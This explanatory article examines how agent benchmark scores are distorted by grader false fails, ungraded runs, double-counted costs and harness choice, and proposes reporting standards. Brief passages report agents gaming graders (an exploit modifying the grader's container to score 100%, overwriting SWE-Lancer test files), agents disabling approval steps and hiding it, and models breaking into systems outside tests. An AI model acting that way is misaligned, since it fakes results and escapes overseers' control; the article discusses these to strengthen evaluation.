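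The example also shows how a grader can miss nearly half of all successes while only a modest share of the failures it records are wrong. Of the 82 failures recorded here, 12 (15%) are wrong.

On OSWorld, Cui and colleagues also reviewed the passes and found no false ones. Counting the 34 false fails as passes would therefore raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 55.9% to about 65%.

Human labels also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had labeled successful and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured with a phone screenshot. If such errors are common, the official graders' recall is higher than the published figures.

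### Physics: experts regrade the benchmarks

False failures can be rarer in physics research than on web forms, even though the research is harder to grade. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 56 tasks based on physicists' own research. Agents submit numerical results, which a program checks, and a manuscript, which another agent grades against a rubric.

The people who wrote the tasks studied 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra, and a team of physicists reviewed their findings. Of the 143 runs recorded as failures, nine, or 6%, were wrongly marked. In one, the agent's manuscript gave the correct energy, but text recognition dropped the minus sign. In another, correct numerical work ended in an error because the task had asked for too large a grid. Correcting all nine raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%, an increase of more than a third, because so few runs had passed originally.

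*FrontierPhysics* cites a study that found far more errors in physics questions with a single final answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which four benchmarks had marked GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. In 143 cases (57%) the question or its reference answer was faulty, and in 95 (38%) the grader had rejected a correct answer. The other 12 (5%) were the model's own mistakes.

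In one of the grading errors, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two are equal, but the grader compares how the expressions are written, so it gave the answer no credit.

The 95% figure doesn't apply to failures on agent benchmarks in general, because GPT-5.6 Sol can solve most of these questions, which leaves few genuine failures. On two of the four benchmarks, the review also covered only questions the model had missed on every attempt, with up to five attempts per question. Some questions were hard to judge. When two students reviewed the same question, they agreed 71% of the time, and a third review settled the rest. All the reviewers could see an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced them.

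GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of the 202 questions. They looked for faults only in questions the model had failed, so any faulty questions it had passed stayed in, and the new score may be too high.

Their results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of solids and other condensed matter, are more convincing. Experts checked every question, regardless of how the model had answered it. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and removed one. With the same grader before and after, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

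## The HAL and τ²-bench leaderboards: scores changed by grading code

The web and desktop audits found correct work that a grader had examined and rejected. A leaderboard can also record a failure when its grader never examined the work. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found about 300 such runs. Liu ran no agents and instead calculated the correct scores and costs from records that two public leaderboards had published. Three of the four errors in the analysis concern the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), and the fourth concerns τ²-bench.

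### A leaderboard built to prevent such errors

Researchers at Princeton University built HAL because published agent scores were hard to compare (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). Teams had tested different models in different harnesses, and few had reported what their runs cost. HAL runs nine benchmarks through one piece of software and lists each agent's accuracy next to its cost. The first round had 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. HAL publishes the full records of its runs, encrypted to keep scrapers from collecting the test tasks.

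Kapoor and colleagues had already caught a serious mistake of their own. One τ-bench harness, from the benchmark's official code, showed the agent worked examples that included actual test tasks. They discovered this by searching the logs with a language model, after paying for the runs. They withdrew the results, and Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* page explains why.

Kapoor and colleagues warned that harnesses "can fail silently, leading to underestimated performance", yet their own leaderboard had such a failure, which Liu found. If people who look for these faults can miss one, leaderboards that nobody audits probably have some too.

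### A grader that waits for the conversation to end

HAL's airline results now come from two harnesses. One is specific to τ-bench, and the other, the HAL Generalist Agent, uses the same general tools and prompts on several benchmarks. Comparing them should show how much accuracy a company gives up by using an all-purpose agent, and the published scores made the loss look large. With OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting, the specialized harness passed 56% of the tasks and the general agent passed 18%.

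τ-bench's code grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. This happens when the simulated customer sends a stop marker or the agent transfers the customer to a human.

The general agent often finished without the customer sending the stop marker that starts the grader. For example, it might change a flight correctly but return its closing summary to the harness instead of sending it to the customer. The customer then never replies, so the run is never graded and keeps a score of zero, which the leaderboard counts as a failure. Rerunning HAL's code would not have exposed the problem, because it would have skipped grading for the same kind of run.

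To work out the correct final database, the grader replays the actions in the reference solution, and copies of these actions end up in the run's record. Liu therefore counted a run as graded if its record contained such a copy or a positive score. This test can't identify a graded failure if the reference solution has nothing to replay, so the main figures cover only the 41 of 50 tasks with actions to replay. On those tasks, the grader had examined 98% of the specialized harness's runs but only 51% of the general agent's.

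### What grading the other half changed

Liu installed the version of τ-bench that HAL uses and replayed each agent's recorded actions without using a language model. Once every run had a grade, the general agent's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed its 13-point gap with the specialized harness.

If $g$ is the share of runs graded, $p$ the pass rate among those runs and $q$ the pass rate among the rest, then

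$$\text{published score} = g\,p, \qquad \text{corrected score} = g\,p + (1-g)\,q$$

The general agent had 613 runs on these tasks. With $g = 0.51$ and a published score of 0.30, $p$ is about 59%. The correction added roughly 77 passes among 300 ungraded runs, so $q$ is about 26%. Leaving out the ungraded runs would therefore also have been a mistake. The general agent would have scored 59%, well above the specialized harness, because the runs that ended properly had also gone better.

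The effect varies by model:

| Model | Specialized harness | General agent, as published | General agent, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
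| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The overall figure of 0.43 also includes Claude Opus 4, which HAL ran only with the general agent, but the tie holds without it. With the nine models in the table weighted equally, the specialized harness averages 39%, and the general agent averages 39% after the correction, up from 25% as published.

The correction changes which harness scores higher only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The specialized harness still leads for seven of the nine models, but for five of those its lead is now three points or less. Its 11-point lead with o3 is based on about 40 runs of the general agent, too few to show that the specialized harness suits that model better. The correction also changes how the models rank with the general agent. GPT-4.1 had the same published score as o3 but is now 11 points behind it.

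Two tests support Liu's figures. Rerunning the grader at each recorded ending reproduced the stored score for all 1,951 graded records. Replaying only the agent's actions reproduced 97% of the specialized harness's scores but 84% of the general agent's. In almost every mismatch for the general agent, the original grader had passed a run that the replay failed. If the replay also wrongly failed some of the ungraded runs, 0.43 is slightly too low.

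τ-bench's rule covers the database and the facts the agent supplied. Sending the customer a last message is arguably part of a customer-service agent's job too, but a benchmark that penalized abrupt endings would have to state that rule and apply it to every agent. A run that stopped before the customer had made every request still fails Liu's regrade if a required change is missing.

### Passes that needed no change

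Some of the extra passes may have required little work. The idle agent scored 38%, so 19 of the original 50 airline tasks pass if the database stays unchanged. Liu's comparison leaves out only nine tasks, so it still includes at least ten of the 19, presumably because their reference solutions look up data without changing it.

If the 300 ungraded runs were spread evenly over the 41 tasks, about 73 would be on those ten tasks, nearly as many as the 77 new passes. Tasks that need no database change could therefore account for almost the whole gain. Their real share is probably smaller, because an agent can fail these tasks by granting a request it should refuse.

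The general agent and the specialized harness tie either way, because both received credit for the same tasks under the same rule. But a score of 0.43 doesn't mean that the general agent correctly changed the database in 43% of its runs. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page also lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and Liu's regrade does not fix them.

### Costs counted twice

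HAL's logging software logs each model call. When one software library passes a request to another, the two libraries can both log it. If a request costs 10 cents and both entries include that cost, a program that adds up all the entries will report 20 cents.

Liu compared HAL's reported usage with two sums, one over all entries and one over only the outermost, or root, entries. HAL's figure exactly matched the sum over all entries in 133 of the 134 runs with logs, where a run is one agent's pass through a whole benchmark. HAL had counted costs twice in 70 of the 134 runs. Across the 133 runs with usable data, the reported total was 36.5% too high.

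HAL's cost column mixed doubled and correct figures, so an agent could look twice as expensive as one that cost the same. If every figure had been doubled, the ranking by price would still have been correct. HAL's charts highlight the agents with the best accuracy for a given budget, and an inflated cost can remove an agent from that group.

Some of the cost differences HAL found are too large for doubling to explain. On a web benchmark that Liu didn't check, Kapoor and colleagues report two agents that differed by two points in accuracy but cost $171 and $1,577. Even if only the second figure were doubled, that agent would still cost more than four times as much. Their finding that general harnesses cost less than specialized ones in 20 of 24 comparisons is less secure, because it could depend on which rows were doubled.

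### The grader's actions in the agent's record

τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution through the same function the agent uses to act. That function adds every action to a list, so the grader's actions follow the agent's as if the agent had taken them too. Liu found them in 68% of 2,334 records.

Suppose an agent books the wrong flight and the conversation ends. The grader replays the correct booking, and the stored list then shows a wrong booking followed by the right one. The run still correctly counts as a failure, but a researcher who reads the list could conclude that the agent noticed and corrected its mistake. Someone who trained a model on the record would be training it on the grader's correct answer.

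This is a problem for the kind of research that HAL's builders recommend, such as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Researchers who analyze logs need to know which actions the agent took, or their findings may partly describe the grader instead of the agent.

Liu separated the model's actions from the grader's by extracting the tool calls from the model's logged replies and matching them, in order, with the stored actions. Any stored action without a matching call belonged to the grader. An earlier version of the audit counted a run as graded only if the reference actions came at the end of its record. It missed 73 of the general agent's runs, in which more actions followed the grader's. Liu published figures based on that version in September and posted a correction on November 2.

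### New grading code for old runs

τ²-bench can grade saved runs again, so Sierra can fix a fault in the grader without paying for new runs. But the score then depends on the version of the grader as well as on the agent, even if the fix is correct.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the banking tasks. Sierra later corrected their grading, announced the change, and published the scores of 17 submissions before and after it. The order of the models changed although no agent had done anything new. Liu regraded Claude Opus 4.5 with version 1.0.1 and got a pass rate of 24.74%, exactly the official figure, so outsiders can reproduce the result if they know which version to use.

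Sierra offers its telecom tasks in two modes. In interactive mode, the customer operates the phone and the agent gives instructions, while in solo mode the agent does everything. To grade a saved run, the software has to rebuild the right mode and replay the run's actions in it. In one regrade, the software failed to recognize an agent type called "llm_agent_solo_gt" as solo and rebuilt the interactive mode instead.

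In the wrong mode, recorded tool calls no longer returned what they had in the original run. The software warned about each mismatch but kept running, and it printed a final score without an error. Four files lost between 59 and 82 points, and one fell from 0.99 to 0.17. Anyone who knows the old score should be suspicious of such a large drop, but a person grading the file for the first time would just conclude that the agent was poor.

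Regrading doesn't always change a ranking. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) repeated the grading of coding agents' patches. In one comparison, 59 of 281 patches faced different software dependencies the second time, and none of them lost its pass. In a separate study, the best candidate and the ranking also stayed the same. Zero losses in 59 are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%, since

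$$1 - 0.05^{1/59} \approx 0.0495$$

Regrading rejected six of a further 15 accepted patches that had been chosen for closer study. This shows that verdicts can change, but we can't estimate how often from a selected set.

### What the maintainers fixed

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced them on their own archive, confirmed them on October 7, and added notices to the leaderboard. This was before Liu's November correction, so the maintainers confirmed the errors but not the final figure of 51%.

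Despite the notices, the front page of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) still listed the top three airline agents in mid-November with the same accuracy and cost as in March. According to the same page, HAL had paused adding new models while the team worked on measuring reliability. The published archives still contain the grader's actions, and Liu has reported the code behind them to τ-bench's own repository.

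An outside contributor proposed two changes to τ²-bench. The first makes the software recognize the misread agent type as solo. The second, still open in early November, makes the regrading command report how many tool results failed to match and lets the user set a limit above which the command stops. Sierra's 2.0.0 release puts results from the old and new major versions on separate leaderboard tabs, with a warning not to compare them. Separating them is sensible, but it doesn't repair the faulty regrade of the telecom files.

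### Checks that cost a few lines of code

Liu proposes reporting every score with its graded fraction, the share of runs that reached the grader, and counting ungraded runs separately on leaderboards. If the score had been reported as "0.30, graded 51%", readers could have seen that they shouldn't compare the two harnesses. The fraction doesn't show how the ungraded runs would have scored, so somebody still has to grade them or count them as failures under a stated rule.

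To calculate costs, a leaderboard should add up only the root entries, or remove duplicate entries for the same reply. It should also print the ratio of the sum of all entries to this corrected sum. A ratio of exactly 2 suggests double counting, but a ratio of 1.4 would be harder to interpret because it could come from a run in which only some calls were nested.

Logs should label each action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's. These labels would have prevented Liu's mistake about the 73 runs, which came from using an action's position to guess who took it. Liu also suggests that the grader replay the reference solution in a separate environment, which would keep its actions out of the agent's list.

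Every score should also come with the versions of the grader and task data behind it. A regrade should print a table of each task's verdict before and after, and stop if too many tool results fail to match. Sierra's banking tables come close to this. Such a table can't establish which version is right, but it shows readers which tasks to check. Inspect Evals, a collection that includes its own version of τ²-bench, similarly warns that its banking scores are not directly comparable with the official ones, because its agents search the documents differently.

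Liu's last proposal is to include a machine-readable errata file in each archive, listing the known errors, the affected records and the rule for correcting them. HAL posts its notices on its website, where someone who downloaded the records in August won't see them. Liu's own September figures have the same problem, since anyone who copied them before the correction still has the wrong ones.

### How far the findings reach

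Liu expects that more such errors remain undiscovered than people have found, because agent benchmarks combine harnesses, graders and logging tools that different people keep changing. That is plausible, but the four cases come from only two leaderboards, which Liu chose instead of sampling from many, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Both leaderboards were also unusually easy to inspect. A leaderboard that publishes only its scores could have all of these faults, and outsiders would be unable to prove it.

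HAL shows that newer generations of models are stronger with or without the four errors. The errors matter to someone choosing between two harnesses or between two agents of similar quality. A company that read the published airline scores might have paid engineers to build a specialized harness, expecting a 13-point gain that did not exist on average.

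## What must be reported for two scores to be comparable

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon trying and failing to decide which of two SWE-bench Verified scores to cite. Both reports named the same model, but their scores were about ten points apart. The two teams had used different harnesses. One team used the official harness, but its version label had since changed, so it was hard to tell which version they had run.

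A score depends on the tasks, the model, the harness, the grader and the rule for runs that break down. To compare two scores, a reader has to know which of these differ.

### How far a change of harness moves a score

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standard harness that runs every model the same way, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from Morph, a vendor of tools for coding agents. The six leading models in SEAL scored within 4.9 points of each other, so changing the harness changed one model's score by about twice the gap between first and sixth place.

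Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model when tasks are long and the models have similar ability. They tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three models in three harnesses and two runs per task. The minimal harness keeps adding to the history and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness summarizes old steps, offers fewer tools, and retries failed calls. The full harness also checks each step and can return to an earlier state.

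| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model scores highest in each harness, although Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness is only half a point, or one pass in 200 runs. Zhang and colleagues also compared how much scores vary with the harness and with the model. The variance of a model's scores across the harnesses averages 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance of a harness's scores across the models (2.37).

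Much of that 7.8 ratio comes from the choice of models and harnesses. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard. They also included a minimal harness that never retries, which few companies would deploy. Without that harness, the ratio falls to about 3.4. They don't claim that 7.8 applies elsewhere.

They also cite much larger gaps from HAL, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a specialized coding harness and 34% in the general agent on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Liu found that half of the general agent's airline runs had never reached the grader. The 34-point gap can't be credited to the coding harness until someone checks what fraction of the SWE-bench runs were graded.

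Some comparisons show smaller effects. The *Veritas* study, by a different team of Zhang and colleagues, cites results from Agents' Last Exam in which swapping one competitive harness for another changed the pass rate by 4.9 to 7.2 points, about a third of the spread between models.

*ShellBench* (2026) runs about a dozen models in five harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi) on 100 everyday tasks, set in untidy workspaces full of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that the four open-source harnesses did only slightly better than Claude Code. The OpenClaw Foundation, which released the benchmark, has an interest in that comparison.

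A harness can also raise a score by using more tokens. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents completed more tasks in Hermes than in OpenClaw with every model that ran in both. But in the second trial, Hermes used 1.90 times as many tokens and cost 1.71 times as much. Without a run of OpenClaw with a similar number of tokens, it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from better design.

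Some gains come without extra spending. In the nine-cell experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 8.5 points higher in the full harness than in the minimal one and cost a third less ($23.05 instead of $34.19), because the full harness shortened the history the model had to process again. With the same change of harness, GLM-5.1 gained 13 points but cost 71% more.

The evidence suggests that the harness has a modest effect on scores when both harnesses are mature and general-purpose, and a large one when either is crude or poorly suited to the task. Even a modest effect matters at the top of a leaderboard. Terminal-Bench 3.0 lists GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 33.8%, a difference of less than half a task out of 74 between models run in different harnesses. The leaderboard does list the harness next to the model, so readers can see that it ranks pairs of model and harness.

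### What a record of the harness contains

Zhang and colleagues propose that every submission include a Harness Card with seven headings. The last column shows their own entries for the full harness.

| Heading | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | where the agent runs, with limits on steps and time | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | the tools, their descriptions and error messages | relevant tools only, short descriptions, structured errors |
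| Context | how much history the model sees, and how the harness shortens it | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five retrieved passages |
| Scheduling | rules for retrying, stopping and delegating | three attempts, return to one of the last three checkpoints |
| Observability | what the harness logs | full logs, ten saved checkpoints |
| Verification | checks on the work before submission | self-checks, output validation, detection of anomalies |
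| Governance | permissions, and where a person must approve | a list of allowed tools |

An entry such as "short descriptions" helps a reader locate a difference between two harnesses, but it doesn't give enough detail to rebuild either one. Rebuilding a harness requires the team to publish its code and prompts, which a vendor may regard as trade secrets.

Disclosing a difference between two test setups doesn't remove its effect on the scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing models either by running them all in one harness or by running each model in several harnesses and reporting the score for every combination. The smallest useful version of the second option has two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, limits and grader throughout. Using a single harness takes fewer runs, but the ranking holds only for that harness, which may suit one model better than another.

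Gertler, Novelli and Floridi add in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) that a harness can change during a run, because some agents now edit their own tools and instructions. They propose five records: what the developer released, what may change, the configuration at the start of the run, every important change during it, and the configuration at the end. Most current products don't produce all of these. Gertler and colleagues found no built-in record in Claude Code of the configuration at the start or end of a run.

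The agent must not be able to alter the software that keeps this record, because an agent that can switch off an approval step could also leave that change out of the record.

The harness affects measured behavior as well as success rates. Gertler and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a production harness and system prompt reduced, by a factor of more than 100, models' measured tendency to break into systems outside the test. They also cite SWE-Bench Mobile, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. With 50 tasks, those scores mean one success and six, so the sixfold ratio is far less certain than it sounds.

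Gertler and colleagues found no common harness record prescribed in any law they reviewed. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation and event logs for high-risk systems, and laws in Colorado, South Korea and California impose other duties. They expect more from leaderboards that refuse undocumented entries and from large buyers that demand documentation than from legislation.

### Testing the grader before using it

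Thirteen items in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist concern reporting. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark builders to publish the data and evaluation code, guard against contamination, define the ability they are testing, and explain how to interpret the results. They also ask for statistical significance, baselines, and an estimate of how much each known flaw changes the scores. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed met every item, and the builders of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own designs.

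The estimate is the most useful of these items, because flaws can push scores in either direction. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, Zhu and colleagues found that weak tests inflated the rate of correct programs by 31 points. In OSWorld's Chrome section, changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Any score that depends on live websites should therefore be reported with the date of the test.

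The *Veritas* study provides a practical way to examine a grader. Its authors wanted to use official verdicts as correct labels, so they first had to find out which graders deserved that trust. They built sets of attempts with known quality and required up to five conditions, which they call gates. Applied to the $38 kettle refund from the first section, these would work as follows:

1. The grader accepts the reference solution, a single correct refund.
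2. It accepts some attempts and rejects others. An empty run and a refund of $83 should both fail.
3. If someone deletes one of the grader's checks, at least one attempt reveals the loss. Without the check for unrelated changes, for example, a run that also refunds another customer would start to pass. If no verdict changes, the set contains no attempt that tests that check.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the attempt or the grader is at fault.
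5. Three repetitions give the same verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed defects in all but one of the official graders they report on. They considered DeepSWE's hand-written tests the strongest of the group, but when they removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 graders accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a correct one. One grader they criticize gives full marks to a data-processing job that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

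When the LLM judge in MCP-Atlas was given the reference claims word for word, it marked all of them as fulfilled on only 475 of 500 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by 5%, but on 100 tasks it rejected numbers that were off by 4%, and on 40 it accepted numbers that were off by 6%.

The first gate can also reveal a problem with the setup. Zhang and colleagues excluded 33 of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks because they could not get a passing reference solution in their own environment. A team that tested an agent in that environment without trying the reference solutions first would blame the agent for failures that no agent could avoid. Such setup problems can give two teams different scores even when they use the same grader.

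Passing the gates does not prove that a grader is sound. *Veritas* tested 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 138 passed all five gates, and the other two got different verdicts on different repetitions. Yet Yu and colleagues had already found tests in the same benchmark that accepted wrong patches. The wrong attempts in *Veritas* were an empty patch and the reference patch without one of the lines it adds, and both are easier to catch than a plausible fix for the wrong problem.

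A report should also state whether the agent could access the grader. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the grader ran its tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the test files in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming, even though they were in a password-protected archive.

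### Which runs count

*Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) specifies a file format for results that gives every example one of three statuses. An example is "valid" if the system returned output in the required form, even if the answer is completely wrong and scores zero. It is "invalid_output" if the form is wrong, and "execution_error" if the call failed before producing any output. Examples with either of the last two statuses get no score, but they count as zero in the average instead of being left out.

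The separate statuses let a reader recalculate the average under another rule, but there are still too few of them for agents. An execution error in Benchy may be a crash in the agent's own code or an outage at the model's provider, and both lower the score equally. The format also has no status for output that the grader never examined, which is the fault Liu found on HAL.

Suppose a team runs an agent five times on each of 100 tasks. In 20 of the 500 runs, the test environment fails before the agent can do anything. In another 30, the agent finishes but the grader never runs. The grader passes 270 of the remaining 450 runs and fails 180.

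| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count all runs | 270 / 500 | 54% |
| Leave out environment failures | 270 / 480 | 56.25% |
| Leave out ungraded runs as well | 270 / 450 | 60% |

A competitor that passed 290 of 500 runs, with no missing results, would score 58%. It would beat this agent under the first two rules and lose to it under the third, although neither agent had changed.

Leaving out the environment failures is reasonable if they had nothing to do with the agent or the task. But if a heavy database crashes the environment mainly on difficult tasks, leaving those runs out makes the remaining set easier. Leaving out ungraded runs is riskier, since on HAL they had gone much worse than the graded ones. Grading them is safest. If that is impossible, the team can report the range of possible scores, from 54% if all 50 missing runs had failed to 64% if they had all passed.

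Another option is to repeat failed runs. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 hours and eight processors to improve published scientific models. When an agent left no saved model that could be evaluated, they repeated the whole run. This avoids missing results, but the agents were told to save their best model, so one that didn't got another 12 hours instead of a failure. They state this rule, so readers can take it into account. They also don't treat their averages as a ranking, because long runs vary so much.

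### How much a score would vary

Running the same tasks again would change the score slightly, and using a different set of tasks might change it a lot. These are separate uncertainties, so a plus-or-minus figure is of little use without a statement of which one it describes.

In the invented example, the five runs on each task are not independent, because an agent that passes a task once is more likely to pass it again. If $p$ is the score, $N$ the number of runs, $k$ the number of runs per task and $\rho$ the correlation between runs on the same task, the standard error for a new set of similar tasks is about

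$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)}$$

With $p$ = 0.54 and 500 independent runs ($\rho$ = 0), the 95% margin would be ±4.4 points. With $\rho$ = 0.5, it would be ±7.6. If the agent always passed the same tasks and always failed the others ($\rho$ = 1), it would be ±9.8, the same as for one run on each task. Repeated runs help measure consistency, but they can't replace a larger set of tasks.

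*ShellBench* gives a margin for each pairing of model and harness, such as ±0.2 points for one that scored 54.1%. With only 100 tasks, the uncertainty about performance on other tasks must be many times larger. The margin can therefore only describe how much the score varies across runs of the same tasks.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an analyst should calculate the difference in score on each task and then the uncertainty of the average difference. Hard tasks lower both scores, and this method removes most of that shared variation. It can detect a difference that comparing two separate margins of error would miss.

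The report also has to name the measure. Rubio-Licht writes that GPT-6 Astra completed 75% of ShellBench's tasks in one test and that the figure fell to 49% after two more. The model's reported accuracy is 62.5%, but one round at 75% and two at 49% would average less than 58%. The 75% and 49% make more sense as pass@3 (the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts) and pass^3 (the share solved in all three). All three numbers would then describe the same performance by different measures.

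Agents with similar accuracy can differ widely in price. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% on ShellBench, 1.1 points behind Astra, but cost $0.17 per run compared with Astra's $1.01. Dividing cost per run by pass rate gives about $0.28 per success for GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.62 for Astra.

### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

If reviewers know how often a grader errs, they can estimate the true success rate. Let $p$ be that rate, $a$ the share of unsuccessful runs that the grader passes, and $b$ the share of successful runs that it fails. The observed pass rate $q$ includes the successful runs it recognizes and the unsuccessful ones it wrongly accepts:

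$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

Suppose reviewers check a random 120 of the 450 graded runs in the example. They judge 40 unsuccessful and 80 successful. The grader had passed two of the 40, so $a$ = 0.05, and failed eight of the 80, so $b$ = 0.10. With $q$ = 0.60, the corrected rate is 0.55 / 0.85, or 64.7%. This rate applies only to the graded runs and doesn't account for the 50 missing results.

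Many audits report different shares, which don't belong in this formula. Dong and colleagues found false fails in 10.7% of the *recorded failures* they sampled, while $b$ is a share of the *successful runs*. For audits that sample by verdict, the right calculation is

$$p = q(1-f) + (1-q)m$$

where $f$ is the share of passes that are wrong and $m$ the share of recorded failures that are really successes. In the example, $f$ is 2 in 74 and $m$ is 8 in 46, which gives 65.3%. The two results differ slightly because the grader passed a somewhat larger share of the reviewed sample than of all 450 runs.

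The correction is unreliable when the error rates come from a small sample. Two errors in 40 runs are compatible with a false-pass rate from about 1% to 17%, and eight in 80 with a false-fail rate from 5% to 19%. Across both ranges, the corrected score could be anywhere from 56% to 73%, a wider spread than the choice of denominator produced.

Borrowing error rates from another agent or benchmark is also unsafe. A weak agent may make obvious mistakes that any grader catches, while a stronger one makes subtle mistakes that pass. An agent that has learned to exploit the grader would have a much higher false-pass rate than the agents in an earlier audit. Mismatched rates sometimes produce an impossible result. If the assumed false-pass rate is 5% and the agent's observed score is 4%, the corrected score is negative.

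A poor grader increases the error in the corrected score, because the formula divides by $1-a-b$. In Li's test of LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 28% of failed runs and rejected 25% of successful ones. The divisor is therefore 0.47, and an error of one point in the observed score becomes more than two points after correction. GPT-6 Sol accepted 7% of failed runs and rejected 79% of successful ones, so the divisor is 0.14 and the same error becomes about seven points. When the divisor is zero, the verdicts contain no information about success.

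If the grader has the same error rates on both agents, correcting their scores for those errors can't change their order. The correction widens the gap between the scores and the uncertainty in that gap by the same proportion. Reversing the order would require evidence that the grader's error rates differ between the agents, which means reviewing each agent's outputs separately.

### What benchmark papers disclose

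Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored the papers behind eight agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, and four older single-answer benchmarks. In each of five areas, they gave a paper 1 point for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| Area | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
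| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost of the runs | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of its runs in a form that met the standard, and none identified its environment by a digest, which is a hash of the software image. A digest always refers to the same version, while an ordinary version label can later point to different software. A provider can put a new model behind an old name, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ask for the date of the run.

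They suggest that the harness requirement, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, lowers the agent papers' scores. Their own figures don't support this, since the agent mean would be 0.36 without that requirement.

The audit was a small pilot in which one person scored twelve papers in a single pass, using only the abstract and code repository for two of them. Several scores were close calls. The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the later reports in which companies announce scores. SWE-bench received only 0.20, partly because it tested models directly and had no agent harness to describe. A high score would have shown only that others could find out how an experiment was done, not that the experiment was sound.

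Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and recommend that harnesses write the record automatically. They provide a template, along with short additions that make two existing harnesses save a file after each run. A leaderboard could require such a file without running any models.

### A sample report card

This card combines their template with the grader tests, run counts and corrections above. The benchmark, the agent and all the figures are invented, and the runs are the 500 from the earlier example.

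| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | ShopDesk 1.2, all 100 tasks |
| Environment | image digest published; reference solution passes all 100 tasks in this setup |
| Model | exact version name and settings published; runs on November 2–4, 2026 |
| Harness | version 3.1, code and prompts public; 50 steps and 30 minutes per run; no changes during runs |
| Grader | version 1.2.4, compares the final database; agent has no access to it |
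| Grader tests | rejects an empty run on 94 tasks and every near-miss on 88; verdicts identical in three repetitions |
| Idle agent's score | 6% |
| Runs | five per task, 500 in all; no reruns |
| Outcomes | 270 passes, 180 fails, 20 environment failures, 30 ungraded |
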